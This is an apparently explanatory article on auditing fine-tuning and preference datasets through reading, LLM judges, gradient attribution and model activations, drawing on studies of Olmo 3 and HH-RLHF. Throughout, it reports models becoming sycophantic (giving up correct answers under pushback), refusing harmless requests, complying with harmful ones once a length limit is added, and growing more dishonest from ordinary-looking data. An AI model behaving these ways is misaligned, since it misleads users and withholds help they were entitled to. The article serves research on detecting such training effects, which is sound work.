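# Auditing fine-tuning datasets for value-laden subsets through a model's internals

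## What does auditing a fine-tuning dataset mean?

Auditing a fine-tuning dataset means searching it for the examples responsible for a tendency in the trained model. Pre-training on an enormous body of text teaches a large language model to predict how a passage continues, but doesn't make it very useful as an assistant. In the stages that follow, called post-training, developers train the model further, or fine-tune it, on examples of how an assistant should answer. These examples shape the model's manner as well as its skills, sometimes in ways nobody intended.

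Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good test case because the institute publishes the training data along with the models. According to the technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), the 32-billion-parameter version scored 92.1 on safety benchmarks before one stage of post-training and 88.9 after it. That stage used 259,922 preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Goodfire, a company that builds tools for inspecting models, writes in its post *Predictive Data Debugging* that a developer trying to explain the drop is "left guessing which of your 260,000 preference pairs did it".

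The score itself is little help, because over the same stage it barely changed for the 7-billion-parameter version, from 89.5 to 89.9. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) measured refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately in four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, most of them trained on this dataset. After the preference stage, the models refused fewer requests of both kinds, and these changes can cancel out in a score that averages over both.

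### What the examples look like

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Each record holds a prompt and a response, and the model learns to imitate the response because training raises the probability of each of its words given the prompt and the words before it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a record in which the prompt asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response is a refusal on the grounds that Alice is fictional. Olmo 3's SFT data has about 2.15 million prompts, most of them much more ordinary.

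Preference pairs come next, often through direct preference optimisation (DPO). Write π for the model in training and π_ref for a frozen copy from the start of the stage. For a prompt x and a response y, DPO defines an implicit reward:

r(y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here β is a constant that the developer sets. Training then minimises −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. This formula depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so the model may learn any difference between chosen and rejected responses, whether or not it relates to quality.

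In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri summarise pair number 297691 from the data for the earlier OLMo 2. The prompt asks for a sarcastic, raging critique of the inconsistencies in a children's television show. The rejected response contains the critique, while the chosen response declines to write it on the ground that sarcasm and rage are not appropriate or productive. The label was presumably meant to mark the better answer, but in training it rewards refusing a harmless request.

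The "chosen" and "rejected" labels often don't reflect anyone's judgment of the responses. For about half of the Olmo 3 pairs, "chosen" means only that a large model (Qwen3 32B) wrote the response, and "rejected" that a very small one (Qwen3 0.6B) did. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 compared responses from a pool of models, and the one it judged worst became the rejected response. If the small model refuses a dangerous request and the large one complies, the pair trains compliance. Goodfire found such pairs in the data, including one whose chosen response plays along with a role-play in which a "rogue AI" must locate a dealer in a lawless fictional world.

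The Olmo developers did catch one such accident. Larger models write longer answers and LLM judges tend to favour length, so models trained on these pairs become wordy. In the chat and multi-turn data, the developers limited the difference in length between the two answers in a pair to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). But they already knew to look for length, which is easy to count.

SFT records teach unintended behavior too. Harmful requests also contain harmless wording, and *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes needless refusals to the model learning to associate that wording with refusing. The auditor's job is to find value-laden subsets, which are groups of examples that reward or demonstrate a trait, whether intended or not.

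### Measuring sycophancy and overrefusal

A trait is a tendency that a model shows across many prompts, so measuring one requires many prompts and a rule for scoring the answers. The scorer is often an LLM judge, a language model that scores answers against a rubric.

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or candour. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) test for three different kinds. The first test measures how often the model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user pushes back. The second measures how often the model sides with the user when it is told the user's beliefs and asked to pick one of two positions. The third scores whether open-ended advice flatters the user's self-image by validating them, avoiding direct guidance, or accepting a premise the model should have challenged.

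Even tests of the same kind can give different results. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked Olmo 3 7B 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it initially answered correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 different ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that it admit the mistake. The share of answers it abandoned rose from 12% to 32% over the DPO stage. On Yang and colleagues' pushback test, the same model went from 60.5% to 63.8%. An auditor looking for "the sycophancy data" therefore has to specify first which form of sycophancy they mean.

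Overrefusal means declining harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. The usual measure is the false refusal rate on prompts that sound dangerous but are not. XSTest, a common benchmark, has 250 such prompts, of which the unmodified model in *Toward Stable Value Alignment* (2026) refused 37 (14.8%). A model that answers everything would score perfectly, so these benchmarks also need unsafe prompts as a control. XSB, the extension of XSTest in *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), has 240 unsafe prompts and 340 safe ones. There is still some disagreement about which refusals count as overrefusal. *SafeSearch* (2025) examined refusals on another benchmark, OR-Bench, and described a number of them as reasonable readings of ambiguous prompts.

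### Displaying, causing and removing a trait

An auditor who flags 10,000 examples as "the sycophantic ones" could mean that the examples display sycophancy, that training on them made the model sycophantic, or that deleting them would remove the model's sycophancy. These are different claims, but people often confuse them.

Examples can cause a trait without displaying it. Blank and colleagues searched the Olmo 3 pairs for anything like the behaviour they had measured. Only 4% of the pairs were multi-turn conversations, only 11 pairs had a user correcting a fact, and in none did the assistant give up a right answer. Training on the pairs still more than doubled the rate of the behaviour. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) built such data on purpose, using an automated search for ordinary-looking SFT datasets that induce traits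 a reader would not expect. Machine learning researchers who read a sample of 64 datasets predicted a side effect correctly in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A frontier language model was correct in 86%. The search selected for data that misleads readers, so side effects should be easier to predict from ordinary data. But Ye and colleagues also cite a case from practice, in which a business-skills dataset made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

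Examples can also display something but leave little trace of it in the model. *Watch the Weights* (2025) estimated that political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the fine-tuning data for an OLMo model, yet found no political direction among those it extracted from the model's weights. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) found that keyword search beat its best gradient-based method at retrieving texts that state a fact. Texts that did not state the fact could still affect the model's prediction of it. How bad an example looks is also a weak guide to its effect on the model. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), wrong and assertive advice tended to have more influence on misbehaviour, but when models were retrained, selecting examples by those qualities worked less well than selecting them by estimated influence.

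Knowing which examples caused a trait is also different from knowing which deletions would remove it, because many examples may teach the same lesson. Blank and colleagues found that some 75,000 pairs were enough to produce the full sycophancy effect, and concluded that more than 70% of the dataset could be deleted without changing it. The trait would survive that deletion even if every deleted pair had contributed to it. This makes it hard to say which examples in a large dataset caused a trait, so an auditor who wants to fix the model should ask directly what deleting examples would do.

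### The retraining test

Scores can estimate how deleting the flagged examples would change the model, but the auditor can observe the effect only by retraining. The auditor removes or relabels the flagged examples, trains again from the same starting checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with the same settings, and measures the trait on prompts that were not used for flagging.

Removing data has effects of its own, so comparing the result with the original model is not enough. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 benign ones. A model trained on this mixture gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.72% of the time. When they deleted half of the data at random, the proportion of bad examples barely changed, but the rate of misaligned answers fell by about a quarter, to 13.94%, so an auditor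 whose method was no better than random deletion would have reported a similar reduction.

So the test needs a random-removal baseline. Let D be the dataset, S the flagged examples, R a random set of the same size, and T the trait's rate after training. The credit due to the audit is

T(D without R) − T(D without S),

and not the drop from T(D). One random set is a thin baseline, since sets differ by luck. Luo and colleagues draw several, and keep the training data in the same order in every run so that reshuffling cannot explain a difference. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026), which deals with requests to delete people's records from fine-tuned models, also repeats the training independently to see how much a model moves when nothing of interest has changed. A shift smaller than that is noise.

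Auditors need to check general ability at the same time. One of the filtered models that Rosser and Lee trained seemed to have lost its habit of citing ethical frameworks. But the fine-tuning had largely failed to make it an assistant, and it scored like the untuned model on every other behaviour too, so the apparent change did not show that the audit had succeeded.

Auditors use scores because testing each of 260,000 pairs alone would take 260,000 training runs and would still miss pairs that matter only in combination. In practice, they rank the data with a score that takes little compute, then use a few training runs to test the top-ranked pairs. The results apply only to the model, training recipe and trait tested. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, the most influential examples differed from model to model. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) used the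 same method on the same model to filter out hidden preferences for dogs and for elephants, and it worked less well for elephants.

Examples can also be rewritten instead of deleted. Luo and colleagues found that deleting their top-ranked examples had little effect on the behaviour, while rewriting the responses in those same examples changed it strongly. Examples that fail a deletion test may therefore still be good places to intervene.

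### Three ways of auditing

The obvious way to audit a dataset is to read it. People can read a sample, an LLM judge can read everything, and text embeddings (vectors that place similar texts near each other) can sort the examples by topic. Reading shows what the examples display, and an LLM judge can also guess how training on them will affect the model.

Gradient-based data attribution looks for the training examples that cause a trait in the model. The gradient of a training example gives the change to the model's parameters that would best reduce its error on that example. If this change would also make the trait more likely, the example gets a high score. Influence functions refine this approach by estimating what would happen if the example had slightly more or less weight in training. The estimate may not hold for deleting thousands of examples at once, because that is a much larger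 change.

An auditor can also use the model's internals. As a model processes text, each layer computes activations, which are long vectors of numbers. Texts that share a property often have activations that differ from those of other texts in a consistent direction. For example, subtracting the average activation on candid replies from the average on flattering ones gives a simple sycophancy direction. A probe is a small classifier, or just a direction like this one, that detects the property from the activations. The auditor can then run every training example through the model and score how far its activations extend along the direction.

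That requires knowing which trait to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. An SAE is a separate network that represents each activation vector as a few active features from a large set. A person can recognise many of these features, such as bold type or the stock phrases of a refusal. Clustering groups examples, or features, that behave alike. When Bhalla and colleagues grouped the data by prompt, the groups often covered only about 0.1% of it, or some 260 pairs. Nobody writes benchmarks for groups as specific as one of these, which consisted of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

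When an example is scored using a model's internals, a high score shows that the example resembles the trait as the model represents it. Yang and colleagues, who score whole datasets this way, state that such scores do not settle causation. Goodfire's argument that the model's own concepts allow a direct measurement of what it will learn, while an LLM judge must guess, is therefore too strong. A refusal feature may also be active both when a model declines to help with a weapon and when it declines to mock a television show, so a reader needs the prompt to distinguish the two cases. Scoring with internals also overlaps with gradient methods, since *Concept Influence* (2026) shows that simple probe scores approximate a version of gradient-based influence.

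"The model's internals" is ambiguous because fine-tuning involves at least two models, the one before training and the one after. Bhalla and colleagues read the preference data through the checkpoint from before DPO. This can give a warning before the training run, but only in terms of concepts the model already has. Yang and colleagues take their sycophancy direction from the final checkpoint, where the trait is fully formed, but by then the model has already been trained on the data.

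Others use the difference between checkpoints, which they measure in different ways. For its probe, Goodfire takes the answers that the models before and after DPO give to the same prompt, feeds both answers through the earlier model, and subtracts one set of activations from the other. Rosser and Lee feed the same text through both models and record how the activations shift. Both methods tie the search to something that changed in training, but both require training the model first.

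## What can be found by reading the data?

Auditors usually read the data first, because doing so requires no training run and no access to a model's activations. The easiest place to start is the documentation. The Olmo 3 report, for example, explains how the preference pairs were labeled, which an auditor could hardly work out from the pairs alone.

Documentation is just as useful for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used dataset of human comparisons, which has about 161,000 training pairs. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic collected it. For the helpfulness part, crowdworkers asked a model for assistance and chose the better of two replies, considering quality, completeness and accuracy. For the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the more harmful of the two. Anthropic deliberately gave them no definition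 of harm. Some workers asked about violent crimes, while another asked what the model would write in alphabet soup, and the dataset gives both conversations equal weight.

Chehbouni and colleagues then read the replies that workers had preferred as less harmful. They drew up three categories from 400 conversations and applied them to a random tenth of the harmless portion, about 4,200 conversations. Only 11.8% of the preferred replies were acceptable, in that the model declined or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and were preferred because the alternative was worse.

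The implications of these figures depend on the training method. SFT on the preferred replies would teach the model the harmful ones too, whereas under DPO a harmful preferred reply can still push the model in the right direction if the rejected reply was worse. An auditor of preference data therefore has to read both replies in each pair.

Looking through the data, Chehbouni and colleagues also found that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmless portion, and words such as "old" and "young" in the helpful one. They hypothesized that a model might learn to treat mentions of some groups as a sign of danger. To test this, they removed every pair whose prompt contained any of 50 identity terms and retrained three small models. Refusals of safe XSTest prompts fell from 33.7% to 23.2% in GPT-2 Large and from 26.0% to 21.4% in OPT 2.7B, but rose slightly in Pythia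 2.8B. These results support the hypothesis only weakly, because the experiment had no baseline in which random pairs were removed, and refusals of unsafe prompts also fell, from 61.2% to 49.2% in GPT-2 Large.

The labels may not reflect real preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often answer without holding an opinion, or make one up on the spot from cues in the question. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy labels in HH-RLHF at about 39%. A reader who disagrees with a label can't tell from the pair alone whether it reflects a different value or a guess.

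### Coding values by hand

A more systematic approach is to write a codebook of values and assign each example to one of them. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) derived seven groups of values from journals of philosophy, ethics and science studies. Five researchers first coded the same 200 HH-RLHF records independently and reached an agreement of 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. They then coded 6,501 records. Information seeking accounted for 37% of these, wisdom or knowledge for 31%, and justice and human or animal rights for 3%.

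Obi and colleagues then trained a classifier on the hand-coded records and ran it over three whole datasets. When people checked 500 of its outputs, they agreed with it 84% of the time. It was weakest on empathy and well-being, two of the values an auditor of sycophancy might care about most.

The results for the two sides of HH-RLHF are almost identical. Wisdom or knowledge made up 33.84% of the chosen side and 33.71% of the rejected side, and justice and rights made up 1.76% of both. This is probably because the codes mostly follow the topic of the conversation, which both responses share. For example, a user's question about how to buy a slave counts under justice and rights, although the assistant only asks whether they are sure. The classifier also processed only the first 128 tokens of each record, which in a long conversation may end before the final reply begins. These counts are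 a reasonable check on which subjects a dataset covers, but they capture almost none of the differences between responses that DPO learns from.

### How much a random sample can miss

Most manual reviews read a random sample, and the chance that it includes a rare subset is easy to work out. If the subset makes up a fraction p of a large dataset, a sample of n examples contains at least one member with probability

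1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a subset makes up 0.1% of a dataset, an auditor who reads a random sample of 500 examples has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.999^500) of seeing at least one example from it. A single odd example rarely looks like a pattern, and the chance of seeing two or more is only 9%. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the auditor must read about 3,000 examples, and for at least five, about 9,150.

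Subsets this small do occur in practice. The prompt groups that Bhalla and colleagues found in the Olmo 3 data often made up about 0.1% of it. An auditor who reads a random sample of 500 pairs from that data and finds nothing can rule out, with 95% confidence, only subsets larger than about 0.6%, or about 1,550 pairs. Random samples are much better for measuring common things. A subset of 5% would supply about 25 of the 500 pairs, and the 4,200 conversations that Chehbouni and colleagues read give their 11.8% figure a margin of error of about one percentage point.

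Sorting the data by topic before sampling does little to raise the chance of including a member of a small subset. Suppose that text embeddings divide the data into 100 equal clusters and the whole 0.1% subset falls into one of them, where it makes up a tenth of the examples. Fifty examples from that cluster will almost certainly include a member. But an auditor who doesn't know which cluster to read must take 50 from each, or 5,000 in total, and a random sample of 5,000 already has a 99.3% chance of including a member. Clustering does place the few members in the sample next to each other, where a reader is more likely to notice them.

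### LLM judges as automated readers

An LLM judge can read every example, so it does not have this sampling problem. But it needs a rubric, and the auditor has to decide before seeing any results which form of sycophancy counts, for example, and whether the judge scores one response or compares two. The judge also needs to see the prompt, because without it a needless refusal can read just like a justified one. If the auditor keeps adjusting the rubric until the flagged examples look right, the results will mostly confirm what the auditor already believed.

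Auditors also need to record how sure a reader must be before calling a label wrong. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 labelling errors in the test portion of HH-RLHF. When Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same pairs, at least two of the three models agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on only 38. The models differed mainly in how sure they had to be, so an auditor's error count could vary fivefold depending on that threshold.

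People can check a judge by hand on a sample, as *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) did to bound the error rate of the judge that cleaned its data. Even a small error rate is a problem when the subset is rare. A judge that finds all 260 members of a 0.1% subset in 260,000 pairs but wrongly flags 1% of the rest would return about 2,860 pairs, of which only 9% belong to the subset. Reading 100 of the flagged pairs would quickly reveal this. Checking what the judge missed is much harder, because any missed examples are rare among the unflagged pairs, and the auditor again has to find them by sampling.

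A judge can also work without a rubric. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) prompts a language model to propose principles that would explain the labels on individual preference pairs. It then groups similar proposals and ranks them by how well they fit the data. The proposals can include traits the auditor hadn't thought of, but they tend to be general.

### What a judge cannot know about training

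A judge reads the text, but what a model learns also depends on the model and how the developer trains it. The clearest evidence comes from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that has no visible connection to it. In the standard experiment, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers may also name cats as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues, who first showed this, warn in their post *Subliminal Learning* that filtering bad behaviour out of the data may not stop a model from learning it.

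*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.4-mini could work out the teacher's instruction from such data. The model was given examples of the number lists, along with its own earlier guesses and how well each one fitted. In 20 runs it never named the animal. For the cat data, its best guess described a strict solver of number puzzles. The paper's own method was to search for a prompt that made the numbers most probable under the model that had produced them, and then ask that model to put the prompt into words. This method named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. But GPT-5.4-mini is a small model and number lists are an extreme case. The frontier model that Ye and colleagues tested on more ordinary-looking data usually predicted the side effects correctly.

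Real preference data can have hidden effects as well. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to select existing pairs whose labels agree with the preferences of a model prompted to show some trait. Hu and colleagues used this method to pick subsets of Tulu 2.5, a public preference dataset, that made models more sycophantic, including models other than the one used for the selection. Lecture notes from MIT attribute such effects to many weak correlations that add up over the dataset and amplify a tendency the model already had. A judge that scores one pair at a time cannot measure their combined effect and has no information about the model's existing tendencies.

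A judge also can't account for the training recipe unless someone describes it. Hu and colleagues recovered the teacher's trait from some datasets that had failed to pass it on to a student. When they changed the training, for instance by updating only the student's token embeddings, some students that had shown no effect began to acquire the trait. The data was the same in both cases, so reading it could not have predicted the difference.

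### What's In My Human Feedback?

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) presents the most developed method for describing preference data without a list of traits. The method uses embeddings from an OpenAI model rather than activations from the model that will train on the data. Each response becomes a vector of 1,536 numbers, and the method subtracts one response's vector from the other's. A separate sparse autoencoder for each dataset learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, about four of which are active for any given pair. A positive feature value means response A has more of some property, and a negative value means response B does.

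The features start out as unnamed numbers. For each one, Movva and colleagues give GPT-5 five pairs with high values and have it describe what distinguishes the two responses, for example "uses emojis". They then test the description's fidelity. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, reads 300 other pairs and picks the response in each that fits the description better, and the researchers correlate its answers with the feature's values. They keep a description if the correlation is statistically significant after correcting for the number of features. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed, compared with 4.9 when they replaced the SAE with principal components, a standard way of summarising vectors. The test is fairly lenient, since a correlation of about 0.18 is enough with 300 pairs. The average correlation was 0.33. Movva and colleagues treat the descriptions as starting points and recommend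 reading examples across a feature's range.

The final step is to find out which features the labels favour. Annotators often prefer longer answers, and many properties go along with length, so the regression includes it as a control:

Pr(A preferred) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ is the same squashing function as in DPO. The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature predicts the label when the two responses are the same length. Movva and colleagues also convert β into a change in win rate, which is how much more often a response wins when it has more of the feature than the other response.

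The features that describe how responses differ are useful even without the labels, because a model can't learn a preference about something that never varies in the data. Annotators for two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mainly in tone and in whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment's responses came from one model prompted to give four answers with diverse values, and they differ much more in content.

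To check how much the features capture, Movva and colleagues used them to predict the labels and compared their accuracy with that of a reward model, a language model trained to predict the same labels directly. Averaged over five datasets, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance. The figure ranges from 93% on LMArena, where the public votes between anonymous chatbots, to 30% on HH-RLHF. On HH-RLHF, even the full embeddings achieved only about half of the reward model's improvement, so the embeddings lacked much of the information the reward model used, even before the SAE was applied.

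The features also match some of the reasons people give. Annotators for Community Alignment explained some of their choices in writing, and an LLM judge compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features. At least one of the four active features matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The high rate for random features suggests that many feature descriptions are general enough to fit a lot of explanations.

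Movva and colleagues' method produced ten features for each of five datasets, and *Inverse Constitutional AI* produced ten principles for each. Of the 50 features, 43 significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles also missed that LMArena voters prefer unsafe answers to refusals. But on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, eight of the ten from each method significantly predicted the labels, and more of the principles than the features remained significant when one regression included both sets.

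### How datasets disagree about refusals

The features about refusing show how much the datasets differ. The table gives the change in win rate for a response with each feature, with length held constant.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 points | 16% |
| Tulu 3 | Fulfils a request that violates content guidelines | +10 points | 15% |
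| PRISM | Won't give personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 points | 20% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 points | 9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 points | 27% |

The labels in LMArena and Tulu 3 favour complying, while those in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF favour refusing. The HH-RLHF labels also penalise vague or evasive answers by 14 points, so its annotators wanted the model to refuse to help with crimes but to be direct about everything else. Developers often mix such datasets, and the conflicting labels may then cancel out or affect the model in ways that are hard to predict. Part of the disagreement could come from the prompts, though. Each dataset has its own SAE and users, and refusals in PRISM are usually about abortion or religion, not crime.

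Movva and colleagues used the LMArena feature to repair the data. They swapped the chosen and rejected labels on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest, then trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters. Its accuracy on the safety questions in the RewardBench 2 benchmark rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. The paper's abstract reports this rise of 37 percentage points as a 37% gain. Accuracy on the other subjects stayed about the same.

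An effect this large from so few labels is good evidence that the feature picks out pairs that matter. It is less clear that a developer would want the repair. In one of the pairs with the feature's strongest values, the prompt asks for an interview with a plane-crash survivor who has apparently eaten the other passengers. One model wrote it and the other declined, so swapping the labels rewards declining to write dark comedy. The safety score counts correct refusals, so it would not show whether the reward model had also come to favour needless ones. Movva and colleagues also did not train a chatbot with the reward model.

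### Is a description of the data enough?

This method describes the dataset without using the model that will train on it. There is a good case that this is enough, because preference training rewards whatever separates chosen from rejected responses, and the regression measures exactly that. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature even if it wasn't the annotators' real reason for preferring a response. The developer can produce the description before any training and reuse it for every model that trains on the data. The description also doesn't depend much on the choice of embedding model. When Movva and colleagues repeated the analysis of HH-RLHF with a different one, they got very similar features.

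The method has blind spots, including rare subsets. With four of 32 features active per pair, the average feature covers an eighth of the data, and few of the published features cover less than 2%. A subset that makes up 0.1% of the data is too small to get its own feature. More features would help. Going from 32 to 128 raised the number of distinct features on Community Alignment from 24 to 72, but the average feature would still cover about 3% of the pairs.

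Text embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct, so Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions. They also embedded the responses without the prompts. Their method is therefore poorly suited to detecting sycophancy in which a model gives up a correct answer, because agreeing with a user who is right can look just like agreeing with one who is wrong.

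The more basic objection is that several features may separate chosen from rejected responses, and the labels alone don't determine which of them a particular model will pick up. The model may already behave as one feature describes, or it may find another easier to learn. A reward model is a favourable test because it is trained only to predict the labels, whereas a chatbot's behaviour can change in ways that no label refers to. Bhalla and colleagues take their features from the model being trained and check their predictions against what DPO changes. They say this check distinguishes their work from that of Movva and colleagues. The pairs that made Olmo 3 7B give in to pushback are a difficult case for any description of the data, since hardly any of them contain a user who pushes back.

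## How do a model's activations score a training example?

To score a training example, the auditor runs the prompt x, followed by the dataset's response y, through the model. The model doesn't generate any text, so each example takes a single pass. Each layer produces one activation vector per token (4,096 numbers long in Llama 3.1 8B). The auditor picks a layer and averages its vectors over the response tokens to get h(x, y). The average excludes the prompt tokens, but they still affect it because each response token's activations depend on all the text before it. The same refusal can therefore have different activations after a request for a poison than after a request for satire.

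A trait's direction v is a vector with the same number of entries, usually scaled to length 1. The simplest score multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results:

s = v · h(x, y)

An example's score is the projection of the response's activations onto the direction. *Concept Influence* calls this the "vector filter" and reports that it took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples.

### Where the direction comes from

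The usual way to find a trait's direction in a model's activations is to have the model act out the trait and its opposite. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) used this method for four traits, which were evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. For each trait, the researchers combined 20 prompts with five phrasings of an instruction to show it, and wrote contrasting instructions to suppress it. An LLM judge scored the responses for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discarded those that scored too low on either. The direction is the average activation on the remaining trait responses minus the average on the opposite ones.

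An auditor could instead fit a classifier, such as logistic regression, to separate the two sets of responses, but the extra work may not improve the results. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) tested how well probes transfer from one model to another and found that directions computed from simple averages did at least as well as tuned logistic regression.

A direction covers only the kinds of behaviour in the responses used to build it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had a language model label their sycophantic responses by type. Few showed emotional validation, so a direction built from those responses may miss training data that teaches it. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, found a similar problem with probes. They trained a probe on each of five sycophancy datasets and tested it on the others. The datasets fell into two clusters,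 and probes worked well within a cluster but poorly across them. Probes did better across clusters when they used only a few directions, obtained by having the model play characters such as a flatterer and a blunt advisor. An auditor looking for several forms of sycophancy should probably still build a direction for each.

If the trait has already appeared in a trained model, the auditor can take the direction from that model's answers. Goodfire noticed that after DPO, OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests when they came with a formatting instruction. Asked to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, the model refused every time. With "no more than 50 words" added, it complied in 95% of attempts, while the checkpoint from before DPO still always refused. From 8,000 generated prompts, Goodfire kept the 150 that showed this pattern most cleanly, and computed

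v = average over prompts of [ h(x, answer after DPO) − h(x, answer before DPO) ]

with both answers read by the checkpoint from before DPO. This direction comes from what the model actually does, and not from its performance of a role. But it also picks up anything else that differs between the two sets of answers, such as their length.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a third source of directions. Each SAE feature has its own direction in activation space, which the auditor can use as v without writing contrasting prompts. Choosing the right feature is hard, since a large SAE can have two million of them.

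### Features that change and features that cause

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, argue that choosing the features whose activity changed most during fine-tuning can select features that don't cause the behaviour. Fine-tuning can change many things at once, and the largest changes may have nothing to do with the trait.

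Their alternative uses only the model that misbehaves. They sample pairs of completions to the same prompt, one with the behaviour and one without. Let a be the activation vector at a token of the prompt, ā the average activation over many prompts, and d the feature's direction. Let g be the gradient of the model's loss on the completion with respect to a, where a higher loss means a less likely completion. The feature's attribution is

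δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

δ estimates how much the loss would rise if the feature's activity were reset to its average. It is large when the feature is unusually active and increasing its activity would make the completion more likely. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average δ over the prompt's tokens and subtract the value for the completion without the behaviour.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested this on one model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of completions, and on another that sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately, using 148 pairs. For each model, they took the 100 features with the highest attribution and the 100 whose activity differed most from a well-behaved model's. They then steered with each feature by adding its direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model wrote. In both models, more of the high-attribution features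 changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger. They expect comparisons of activity to do even worse after broader fine-tuning, which would include preference training on hundreds of thousands of varied pairs.

The same feature ranked highest in both cases. Steering with it raised misaligned answers by 53% and inappropriate validation by 40%, but a feature that causes a trait isn't necessarily good at detecting the data that teaches it. The texts that activate this feature most are heated political arguments, so an auditor who used it to look for sycophantic training data would probably flag a lot of angry writing about politics.

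### Subtracting a baseline

A high projection doesn't show that training on an example would change the model, because the model may already answer that way. The projection difference corrects for this by subtracting the activations on the model's own response to the same prompt, y′:

s = v · [ h(x, y) − h(x, y′) ]

Because both responses answer the same prompt, the subtraction also removes much of the effect of the topic. However, the model has to write a response to every prompt, which raised the time for 1,000 examples from 57 to 142 seconds in *Concept Influence*. One dataset of wrong solutions to school mathematics problems made models more "evil", although nothing in the text looked evil. On this dataset, the plain projection sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples. The projection difference did better but was less reliable than gradient-based methods.

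In a preference pair, the rejected response can serve as the baseline. The pair's difference vector is

d = h(x, chosen) − h(x, rejected)

and the auditor compares d with v. This suits DPO, which learns only from the gap between the two responses. It also isolates a signal that is hard to see in single responses. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) plotted the activations of chosen and rejected responses and found that the two groups mostly overlapped, although their averages were clearly apart. The gap was less pronounced in HH-RLHF, which fits the evidence that its labels are noisy.

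Goodfire's direction points towards complying, and its highest-scoring pairs reward compliance with crude or harmful requests. Pair 297691, in which the chosen response declines to write a sarcastic critique of a children's show, scored −0.57, close to the bottom of the ranking. Someone auditing the same data for overrefusal could therefore start from the bottom.

The last option is to compare two checkpoints on the same text:

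s = v · [ h_after(x, y) − h_before(x, y) ]

Rosser and Lee's shifts in activations measure how training changed the model's processing of an example, not how the example changed the model. If thousands of examples teach the same lesson, the activations may shift on all of them, including any that contributed nothing to the change.

The shift may also be small for some properties. *Represented but misread* (2026) trained probes to identify who or what wrote a text. Probes trained on base models worked almost as well on the post-trained versions when applied to the activations on the text itself. The bigger changes were at the positions after the text, where the model forms its answer. If traits behave like authorship, averaging over the tokens of a training response could miss much of what post-training changed.

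### Projection or cosine?

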